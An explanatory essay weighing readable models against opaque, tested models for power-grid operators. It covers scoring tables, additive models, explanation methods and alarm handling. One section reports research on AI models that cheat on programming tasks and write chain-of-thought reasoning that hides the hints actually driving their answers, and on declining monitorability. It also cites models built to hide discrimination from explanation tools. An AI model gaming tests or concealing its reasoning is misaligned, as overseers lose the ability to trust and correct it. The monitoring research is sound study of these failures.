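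The table covers all eight combinations of conditions, and the operator can work them out mentally. Rerunning an opaque model with a different wind reading would show the result for only that case. An engineer reading the table would notice that no warning can appear unless the load is high, because the other two conditions add up to only 3. The engineer might not want that rule for a line at 89 per cent with no wind and its parallel line out. A readable model gives people grounds for deciding whether to trust it. Sometimes they will decide not to, so, as Rudin and colleagues point out, readability doesn't necessarily create trust.

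Doctors have used scoring systems for decades, often building them from experience or by rounding the weights of a statistical model. Rounding can make the model much worse. If the weights are 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and many other small values, only the 5 and the 6 are left after rounding, although the small weights may have mattered a great deal together. An algorithm called RiskSLIM avoids this by searching for whole numbers from the start. It minimises the sum of a penalty for wrong predictions, which is greatest when the model is confident, and a penalty of λ for every condition in the scoring table. Each score must be a whole number between −10 and 10. Researchers used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, a score that intensive care units use in treating critically ill patients.

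The weakness of such a table is its sharp cut-offs. A line at 89 per cent gets no points for load, while lines at 91 and 130 per cent both get 3.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model smooths those edges by replacing each fixed score with a curve. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here y is the outcome, which is 1 if the line drops out and 0 if it doesn't, so E[y] is the probability that it drops out. Each xᵢ is an input such as load or wind speed, and the curve fᵢ gives that input's contribution. The baseline is b. The function g converts the probability, p, to a scale on which contributions can be added, usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

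Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 10 per cent. A load of 95 per cent adds 1.5 and low wind adds 0.7, so the total is 0, or a probability of 50 per cent. If the operator drops the wind term because the wind sensor is broken, the total falls to −0.7 and the probability to about 33 per cent. Fitting software usually centres each curve on zero, so dropping the wind term is roughly the same as assuming average wind.

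A person reads the model by looking at one graph per input. The traditional method of fitting the graphs, backfitting, adjusts one curve at a time to account for what the others leave unexplained. The explainable boosting machine, a popular modern version, uses many tiny decision trees instead. Each tree uses one input and corrects a little of the remaining error. The algorithm cycles through the inputs many times, then adds up all the trees for each input to make its curve.

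Adding curves together misses effects that depend on two inputs at once. Low wind, for example, may hardly matter on a lightly loaded line but matter a lot on a heavily loaded one. The model can therefore include terms for selected pairs of inputs, such as load and wind, each shown as a coloured grid with one input on each axis. Engineers can also require a curve to go in one direction, so that predicted risk never falls as load rises. If they restrict every curve to a few steps with whole-number heights, the model becomes a scoring system again.

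### The asthma lesson

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals hoped to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that neural networks were the most accurate models available. On one data set, a neural network had a 0.86 chance of giving a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The chance was 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum.

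Another team in the project fitted readable rules to the same kind of data, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide on admissions would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home.

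The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma variable, but they didn't know what else might need fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, accepting its lower accuracy. It had also learned the false lesson about asthma, but they could correct the asthma weight by hand.

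Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients from the project. It had 46 single-input terms and terms for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, and was slightly more accurate than the opaque models they tried. The asthma effect appeared again, along with two effects that the original researchers had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, probably for similar reasons. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the team to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently entered all normal heart rates as zero.

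The case is good evidence that readable models help experts find faults in data before anyone relies on a model. It is weaker evidence that an operator under time pressure would notice such a fault. The readers also needed medical knowledge to recognise the asthma rule as dangerous, since the model showed only a correlation. An expert who can edit the model could also delete a surprising pattern that was true. Removing the asthma term might leave part of its effect in variables that share information with it, such as lung disease, so the team would need to test the model again after every edit.

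### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

The hospitals would have had an easier choice if a readable model had been as accurate as the neural network from the start. Rudin thinks readable models often can be, at least when the data are tables of meaningful measurements, and that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability is largely a myth. Benchmark comparisons can test that claim directly, but she also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist.

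Suppose a utility has records of 400 line failures, some with the wrong time or no weather data. Many models will fit these records almost equally well. One might use the wind at the nearest mast, another the wind at an airport, and a third the temperature of the conductor. The records are too few and too noisy to show which is best. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

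Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) define the idea precisely in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. They start with a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and find the lowest error any of them achieves on the training data. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin, θ, of that minimum. If the best model has an error of 8 per cent and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 9 per cent or less. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set.

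A large Rashomon set is likely to contain models that differ widely. Simple functions can probably approximate some of these closely, and a close approximation to an accurate model is itself fairly accurate, so an accurate simple model probably exists. The proofs assume that the simpler class of models can approximate the more complex class well enough, which a large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee by itself. They also don't make the simple model easy to find.

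A Rashomon set is hard to measure directly, but Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy indirect check. The utility can run several standard methods, such as a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. The team gained more by interpreting the results and repairing the data, which included free-text trouble tickets and records of cables from the 1890s. By her account, the most accurate models this process produced were sparse.

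Semenova and colleagues also tried model classes of increasing complexity on 52 data sets. On all of them, training error fell at first and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio shrank. A follow-up, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), argues that noise in the data makes good simple models more likely, and that practitioners need to know only that there is some noise, not how much. Most records of rare equipment failures contain some noise, so the argument applies to them.

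Models that are equally accurate on average can still differ in important ways. Two failure models may both have an error of 8 per cent but make completely different predictions for the first hot, windless week, and ten years of data from mild summers can't show which is right. Rudin sees this as an opportunity for engineers to choose the model that makes physical sense to them. This seems right for a grid, where the physics of a hot conductor is well understood, but it is less reassuring in fields where experts' intuitions are poor.

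The argument only gives a reason to expect that a search for a readable model will succeed, so someone still has to do the search. This takes computing time and expert labour, and a company that charges for each prediction has little incentive to find a formula its customers could use for free. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box for certain high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

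### Readable parts in larger systems

Control rooms use photographs, sound and text as well as tables. For these other inputs, where a single pixel or word means little by itself, neural networks have a clear advantage over the families described above. Designers can still use the opaque model only for perception. A neural network could estimate the distance between the line and the nearest tree from photographs, and a readable rule could add 2 points if the distance is under four metres. The utility can test the network against distances measured on the ground, and the operator can see how much of the warning depends on the network's estimate.

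The boundary between the parts needs some care. *AI Engineering* (Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya, 2019) advises teams to keep components loosely coupled, so they can replace one without rebuilding the others, and to set checkpoints for tracing and justifying decisions. *The Systems Engineering Approach in Times of Large Language Models* (Cabrera, Schooling and colleagues, 2024) describes designs in which a person, a fixed policy or another model checks an AI component's output before the rest of the system uses it. For example, a fixed policy might reject any estimate in which a tree has moved five metres in a minute.

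Designers can also make the perception component partly readable. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It bases its answer on a weighted sum of the similarities. The screen shows the comparisons the network actually used, so no second model is needed to approximate them. But the network also learned how to measure similarity, and a user may still not know why it rated two throats as alike.

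Language models are opaque, but they can write things that people can read. An engineer could ask one to draft the scoring table, or a short program that checks switching proposals. Once people have tested and approved the program, the utility can run it without the language model, and anyone reviewing a decision can read the rule that was applied.

*Interpretable Context Methodology* (Van Clief and McDermott, 2026) applies this idea to whole workflows. It divides a job into numbered folders, one for each stage. At each stage, a language model reads its instructions and the previous stage's output from plain-text files, then writes its own output to another file. Ordinary scripts do mechanical work such as fetching data. A person can open and edit each output file before the next stage begins. On a power grid, one stage might summarise the day's maintenance reports and the next might draft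 a switching plan. An operator who spots a wrong date in the summary can correct it before it affects the plan.

The language model's computation within each stage of such a workflow is still opaque. A person reading the summary can see what it contains but not why the model left out a report. Van Clief and McDermott therefore go too far when they cite Rudin and call the workflow inherently interpretable because people can see everything passed between stages. The method also suits only jobs that proceed one step at a time, and someone has to restart a failed stage by hand.

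### Sparse neural networks

Researchers are also trying to make networks easier to understand. In an ordinary language model, almost every neuron connects to many others, and most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing most connection weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

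The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as ending a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or group of connected parts, that could still do it. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another registers which kind it is. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. The model could still do its tasks when the researchers froze everything outside the relevant circuits at average values, but did much worse when they disabled the circuits. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

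Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One model measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the model did close nested lists incorrectly when given one. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. An operator would want this kind of knowledge about when and why the failure model will be wrong.

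The evidence that sparse models can be interpreted comes only from small models so far. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build leading models this way. Each circuit they interpreted by hand took a researcher roughly a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights have meanings that can be described individually, far more than in ordinary networks. Even so, specialists can trace such a network one task at a time, but an operator would need to follow its full rule, so it isn't yet an inspectable model for that operator.

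### Unreadable inputs and sheer size

A readable rule, such as a table of points that add up to a warning, may depend on inputs that nobody can read. If the table has a row for "high vegetation risk, 2 points", and a neural network rates the risk, the operator can check the addition but not the rating. The table is still useful because the operator can see whether the warning would stand if the network were wrong. It becomes less useful as more rows depend on opaque components. If they all do, the operator can see how the system combines its judgements but almost nothing about how it reached them.

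Any of these models can become too large to read. A person can follow a tree with 16 leaves, but not one with 5,000. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms. To make it readable, they sorted the terms for each patient and showed the ones that contributed most. For one patient, the top terms were the numbers of earlier hospital stays. Every number on such a list is exact, unlike those in an approximate explanation, but the doctor sees six terms out of thousands and has to trust that the rest contain no false lesson like the one about asthma.

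## The case for opaque models, tested and explained afterwards

A doctor who sees only six of a model's more than 4,000 terms has to rely on tests of the whole model, as the user of a neural network does. Some doctors and philosophers think such tests should decide which model to use in any case. On their view, the utility should choose the failure model that predicts best on cases that weren't used to build it, and put its remaining effort into finding out where that model stops working.

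### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine is the usual precedent for relying on opaque models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. They used both drugs because patients improved. Treatments based on plausible theories, by contrast, have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that this theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. They developed more lung cancer than the comparison group and died at a higher rate, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

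Experts can be opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a dose for a patient with three other illnesses may be unable to say how she weighed them. The utility can rerun a neural network on 10,000 old cases, which nobody can do with the doctor's judgement.

Choosing a readable model over a more accurate opaque one also leads to more errors. Suppose 100 lines fail over several years. The opaque model would have warned of 90 failures and the scoring table of 84, with the same number of false alarms. Anyone who chooses the table needs a reason to think its readability will prevent at least six failures, perhaps because operators will notice broken sensors. This argument does not apply if the two models are equally accurate. Both sides could probably accept a rule Rudin has suggested, which would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs just as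 well.

Defenders of opaque models also read the asthma case differently. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often under the care they received, so the model correctly predicted who dies given standard treatment, which was all its data could support. But the hospitals wanted to know who could safely go home. Being able to read the model doesn't make it suitable for that decision, and people who find its rules plausible may be more tempted to use it for decisions that nobody has tested. These defenders would test a model on the exact decision it will inform and discourage other uses, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. They seem right about causation, but the original researchers discovered the mismatch through a readable rule.

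Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, doubt that drugs are the right comparison. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone must be able to control the machine when it fails in certain ways. AI may need similar care, since it can become less reliable when its inputs change and can treat some groups of patients worse than others. Clinical trials are also slow and expensive, and their participants may not resemble the patients doctors see. Explanations could save some of that expense by exposing medically implausible models before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues think developers should test every model thoroughly and then decide separately how much explanation its use requires.

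### Explaining one prediction or auditing many

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known medical case against relying on explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They prefer thorough validation across varied populations. As Cinà and colleagues summarise their argument, explanations may help people understand a model's general behaviour, but users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible and must rely on intuition.

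Suppose a neural network predicts from an infrared photograph that a cable joint will fail, and highlights the left side of the joint. The operator sees a hot spot there and agrees. But the network may have based its prediction on a reflection in the same place, and the highlighting would look the same either way.

Explanations can still be useful to engineers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends them for auditing and monitoring a system to catch its flaws and biases. An engineer who collects 5,000 highlighted photographs might find that the date stamp is highlighted in a third of them, while an operator looking at just one might dismiss the highlight as noise.

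Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to data such as images, where a single pixel has no meaning of its own. A blood glucose reading is meaningful by itself, so if a model treats a worrying laboratory result as harmless, a doctor can see this and disregard the prediction. Load and air temperature are more like glucose than like pixels, so the objection is weaker for a failure model that uses tables than for the network that processes photographs.

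### Where no readable rival exists

When the data is in tables, the utility can choose between a readable model and an opaque one. It has less choice with photographs, free-text maintenance reports or long sequences of actions. If 100 switching actions are possible at each step, there are 100 billion billion ten-step sequences. A tool that has learned which few are worth examining probably depends on patterns that nobody could put into a short table.

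The operator may be able to check the proposed plan without following the search that produced it. The plan is a list of ten actions, and a standard power-flow calculation can show whether any of them would overload a line. This is a strong argument for opaque tools whose output is easy to verify. It doesn't apply to a prediction that a joint will fail, which the operator can verify only by waiting to see whether it does.

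Rudin replies that partly readable image models, like the network that identifies birds, need not lose accuracy. She has worked on healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk, and reports that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Those fields rely heavily on tabular data, so her experience is less informative about photographs or language.

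A partial substitute now exists for language. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Its developers labelled the training text with a library of more than 33,000 human-readable concepts and inserted a layer between the main network and the output. This layer makes the score for each possible word an exact sum of contributions, many of them from labelled concepts. A user can see which concepts favoured a word and strengthen or weaken one without retraining the model.

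The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The main network, which determines how active each concept is, remains opaque, and some information reaches the output through a channel with no human labels. The model is therefore not inspectable, because an operator couldn't follow the whole rule. Still, its results suggest that developers can make a language model easier to examine without giving up most of its ability.

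### How explanation after the fact works

An engineer who chooses an opaque failure model can still explain its predictions in several ways. Suppose the model predicts a 45 per cent risk that the overloaded line will fail on a hot evening.

One method is to fit a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque one near a single case. A program creates thousands of slight variations on this evening's conditions and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the variations closest to the real case. LIME, a widely used version, chooses the simple model g that minimises

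Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + penalty for the complexity of g

Here z is a variation, f(z) is the opaque model's prediction for it, and w(z) is larger the closer z is to the real conditions. The answer might be that each extra percentage point of load adds 1.5 points of risk. This holds only near those conditions. The engineer has to decide how wide a neighbourhood to use, and a wider one may give a different answer.

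Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns together. Here the group consists of the model's inputs, and they divide the rise in risk above a baseline. Suppose the opaque model gives these predictions:

| Conditions | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Normal load, normal temperature | 10 per cent |
| High load only | 20 per cent |
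| Heat only | 15 per cent |
| High load and heat | 45 per cent |

If the program adds high load first, the risk rises by 10 points, and heat then adds another 25. If it adds heat first, the risk rises by 5 points, and high load then adds another 30. Each factor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders. This is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points for high load and (25 + 5) / 2 = 15 points for heat, which add up to the total rise of 35 points.

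With n inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the prediction when only those inputs have their present values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With 20 inputs there are more than a million groups, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate Shapley values from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

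The table shows that bringing the load back to normal would cut the risk from 45 to 15 per cent, a fall of 30 points, but an operator could easily misread the load's Shapley value of 20 points as the expected fall. The two figures differ because high load and heat together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley method assigns half of this extra to each. This is a reasonable way to share out credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of an action.

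A counterfactual explanation comes closer to such a forecast. It gives the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the output, such as "no warning if the load were 88 per cent instead of 95". Rudin points out that the smallest change may differ from person to person. One loan applicant might find it easiest to reduce a debt by $1,000, and another to find a better-paid job. A grid operator can reduce the load but can't increase the wind. A counterfactual also describes only the model, which may have learned a correlation with no causal basis. If the model associates risk with the age of a line's paint, repainting the line will lower the predicted risk without changing the danger.

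### How these explanations mislead

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed. By the early 2020s, they had good evidence that popular explanation methods could be unfaithful. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that these methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, such as how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input, how much each input contributed to the output, or the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the output. But an operator who sees only one ranking won't know whether another method would have reversed it.

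An explanation can also hide the real basis for a model's decisions. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that deliberately discriminated by race but whose explanations pointed to harmless inputs. The models exploited a weakness in both methods, which probe a model with artificial cases that may look quite unlike real data. This matters most when a vendor supplies both the model and the explanation and would profit from hiding something.

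Later work has reduced these problems without removing them. Cinà and colleagues recommend keeping unrealistic cases out of approximate SHAP calculations and point to new methods that attach a margin of error to each Shapley value. Madsen and colleagues deal with the artificial cases during training. Steerling-8B is trained on text with some words blanked out, so blanking out a word to measure its effect gives the model a familiar kind of input. This approach works only if developers plan for it before training.

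Even a faithful explanation may not show whether a prediction is right. If the failure model relies on a broken temperature sensor, a faithful explanation will still attribute 15 points to heat. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn that an explanation can persuade people while giving little evidence that the prediction is dependable. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

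### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A software agent planning a switching sequence might write that it will close one breaker before opening another because the second line has no spare capacity. The operator can check that claim against the instruments before the agent operates either breaker.

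This text differs from a surrogate or a Shapley value because the model writes it before the answer and uses it as input for what follows. On a long problem, the model may need the written steps as working memory, much as a person needs paper for long division. The text is then part of the computation, and it may reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that an automated monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. They also advised developers not to train the reasoning to look acceptable, because that could make it less informative.

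A model's written reasoning can still omit what influenced its answer. Madsen and colleagues note that a chain of thought may give a plausible reason unrelated to the computation that produced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions and examining the cases in which a model changed its answer to follow the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and answering a short question with a hint takes little working memory, so the results may understate how much the reasoning reveals on harder tasks.

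A more capable model is not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability, roughly how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from evidence such as its written reasoning, had fallen in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. A utility that relies on reading an agent's reasoning would therefore have to remeasure, with every new model, how often the reasoning reveals a known fault. Suspicious reasoning is a good reason to pause and investigate a plan, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the plan is safe.

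### An architecture built on testing

If explanations are this unreliable, the case for opaque models depends on the quality of the tests. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues describe the standard sequence for clinical prediction models as development and internal validation, then external validation, then studies of the effect on care. A utility could follow the same sequence. After the vendor's own tests, it would replay its own records through the model, much as Green's proposal would require, checking that they included heatwaves and storms. It could then run the model for a season before showing any operator its output. One check is calibration, which means that of the occasions when the model gave a risk of about 40 per cent, roughly 40 per cent should have ended in failure.

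Researchers often skip these steps. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4 per cent of machine-learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals include external validation, and that even fewer quantify uncertainty. Nobody can check an opaque model by reading it, so without such tests there is no evidence that it works elsewhere.

Rare failures are difficult to test for. If a model makes no dangerous error in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To bring that limit down to one in 10,000, the utility would need about 30,000 trials without such an error. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a research workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that testing gives no formal guarantees and that engineers lack adequate measures of how much of a system's behaviour their tests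 cover.

The model should therefore give an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, although these estimates, like conformal prediction, are least dependable when conditions are new. A 2020 study by Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà found that uncertainty estimates did not reliably detect patients who differed from those in the training data. A separate program can check for unfamiliar inputs instead. Cabrera and colleagues describe a design in which such a detector identifies when a learned component is likely to behave incorrectly, so that the rest of the system can avoid using that component.

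Hard limits, such as the interlock that protects the hospital's second cable, can stop errors that neither the tests nor the detector caught. A short thermal calculation could also block any switching command that would overheat a line within 15 minutes. The limit should use different sensors from the model, because otherwise a single broken thermometer could mislead both. Comparing a model's predictions with independent evidence can also catch errors. Rudin recounts that during the California wildfires of 2018, a proprietary model that Google used rated the air as ideal for outdoor activity. People could see that something was wrong without understanding the model, because several other models rated the air as dangerously bad and there was ash on their cars.

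Once the model is in use, the utility has to keep measuring its performance, but operators' responses to warnings can distort the results. If an operator reduces the load after a warning and the line doesn't fail, the warning looks like a false alarm, although it may have prevented a blackout. A vendor who retrains the model on such records could repeat the asthma mistake and teach it that heavily loaded lines are safe. The utility should record what the operator did after each warning, and it can also test the model against something it measures whether or not the operator acts, such as the temperature of the conductor.

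A vendor may also change the model without telling the utility. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When nobody knows the correct answers, the claim may have to be comparative, for example that the new version misses no more failures than the old one. If a measurement drifts outside its agreed range, or the vendor installs an update, the utility would have to renew the evidence before relying on the model again.

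## Choosing what the operator sees

A warning from a well-tested model helps only if the operator notices it. On the evening of the overload, it competes with voltage readings, weather forecasts, maintenance notices, alarms from protective relays and calls from neighbouring control rooms. Designers can let software choose which of these operators see, or they can try to show the condition of the whole grid in a form operators can grasp quickly.

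### From alarms to tasks

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem from inside RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid. As the grid became more complicated, control rooms added applications and screens. Operators now try to "supervise everything" on dozens of screens, and must work out for themselves which alarms belong together and which matter most. Marot and colleagues think people could manage this with up to about ten applications. This approach no longer scales because renewable energy makes flows harder to predict, operators run the grid closer to its limits, and the data they need to anticipate problems is growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

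The researchers want to replace this with hypervision, which organises information by task instead of by alarm. The operator would see the overloaded line as a single task, with its priority, the time left, and the possible remedies with an estimate of how well each would work. The display would also include the system's information about the cause, recent related events, and the colleagues involved. The operator could postpone the task or pass it to a colleague. Afterwards the system would record the decision.

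Many tasks would come from forecasts of problems that have not happened yet, so an alarm list would be little help with them. In one of the researchers' examples, an operator starts monitoring two areas at 7:00. An incident in the first area at about 9:00 would overload some lines, but three remedies would still be available afterwards. An incident in the second area at about 8:30 would have only one remedy, which is preventive, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to use it. The forecast for the second area may be unreliable, and acting there may weaken the first area. In the first area it may be best to wait, since a simulation at 8:00 might show that the problem has disappeared.

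Marot and colleagues propose Hypervision as a design but don't report testing whether it helps operators make better decisions. They acknowledge that automatic ranking can introduce selection bias, so they would let operators create, edit and reorder tasks. Operators can correct a bad ranking this way only if they know about the problem the software ranked too low or left out. If the software never creates a task for the grass fire, the operator has to learn of the fire some other way.

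Recommending remedies also carries a risk. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots encountered icing in a simulator. Some had a display that showed where ice was building up, and others had one that gave commands for dealing with it. Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots given commands did worse than those given information about the ice. A hypervision screen might therefore show the cause of an overload first, and the remedies only after the operator has looked at the cause.

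### Alarm floods

The best-documented cases of overload come from process plants. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after its operators cut back the emergency cooling. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The operators couldn't see some key indicators from where they worked. The commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to pass on lessons from a similar incident, so a better alarm system might not have prevented the accident.

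In July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator, lists a shut valve that the control system showed as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and too many alarms for operators to respond effectively. According to HSE's guidance sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000), the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every two or three seconds.

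Engineers have since agreed on some targets, published in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021). In steady operation, an operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes, because a person needs roughly that long to assess a problem, act on it and see whether the action worked. During an upset, the target is at most ten alarms in ten minutes. A higher rate counts as an alarm flood, which lasts until the rate falls below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1 per cent of its time in alarm floods. The rate at Milford Haven was about 12 times the limit for an upset, even when divided between two people.

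The alarm limit for upsets is hard to meet. Engineers measured 37 operator consoles in the 2000s and found that about a third met the target for normal operation, but only two came close to the one for upsets. The gap was even larger at nuclear plants. *Synopsis* (Campbell Brown, 1997), an account of an engineering conference on alarm floods, cites a survey in which the typical flood rate was 600 alarms a minute, too many for anyone to read, and the target was six. Another speaker at the conference had visited British power stations and chemical sites and found that operators sometimes accepted alarms "blindly".

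### Letting the machine select

Suppressing alarms that mean little in the plant's current state can reduce a flood of alarms. When a maintenance crew disconnects a line, its voltage falls to zero, and the operator learns nothing new from a low-voltage alarm. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, software automatically moved such alarms from the main list to a list of background information. Campbell Brown reports that operators received about 730 main alarms a day with this and two other measures, and would have received about 6,500 without them. But 730 a day is still one every two minutes, about five times the target for a single operator.

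Aircraft suppress some alerts depending on the phase of flight. Mosier and colleagues note that during busy phases such as take-off, some systems delay even certain critical alerts, including engine failure, because a distraction then could be more dangerous than a short delay. This works only if the system correctly identifies the current state of the equipment it monitors. On a power grid, for example, the software will suppress an alarm that matters if the records still show a line as disconnected after the crew has put it back into service.

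Software can also group alarms by cause. Sizewell B had four duplicate sets of reactor protection equipment, and engineers could reduce 696 alarms to 233 by giving each cause a single alarm. At an Australian steelworks, an identical unit had produced floods of up to 500 alarms a minute. An expert system there compared incoming alarms with known sequences and could identify about 800 root causes. It could warn the operator before a sequence was complete, and the operator could inspect the decision tree behind its conclusion, which makes its grouping easier to check than a neural network's.

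Sizewell's operators resisted having fewer alarms and gave little support to grouping them. Campbell Brown's account suggests they resisted fewer alarms because they were used to busy screens, and habit may explain their view of grouping too. But there is also a sound reason to dislike grouping. If one failed pump has already lit the group heading, a second pump in that group may fail without changing anything on the main screen.

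Alarms that keep switching on and off need different treatment. The Drax power station temporarily silenced, or shelved, any alarm that occurred ten times within five minutes. The first shelving lasted 20 minutes. If the alarm kept repeating, each further shelving lasted twice as long as the one before, up to 640 minutes. These numbers came from experience rather than theory. A limit of more than ten hours seems long for a fault that might become serious in the meantime.

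### When is an interruption worth it?

A rule based on plant state takes no account of how busy the operator is. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; originally 1999) gives a more general rule for office computers. The software should send an alert when the expected harm from delaying it is greater than the expected harm from interrupting the user.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a second line on the grid is about to overload, and that an overload would do 50 units of harm if the operator learned of it late. The expected harm from delaying the alert is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Interrupting an operator who is reading a routine report might do 2 units of harm, so the software sends the alert. Interrupting one in the middle of a switching operation, where losing track of a step could be dangerous, might do 8, so the software holds the alert. With these figures, the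 software interrupts an operator who is reading a report if the chance of an overload is above 4 per cent, and one who is switching if it is above 16 per cent.

The software rarely knows exactly what a person is doing. Horvitz and colleagues estimate it from evidence such as the calendar, typing, mouse movements and sounds in the room, and then take an average:

expected cost of interruption = Σ (probability of each activity × cost of interrupting it)

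If the software estimates a 70 per cent chance that the operator is reading and a 30 per cent chance that they are switching, the expected cost is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8. This is less than 5, so the software sends the alert.

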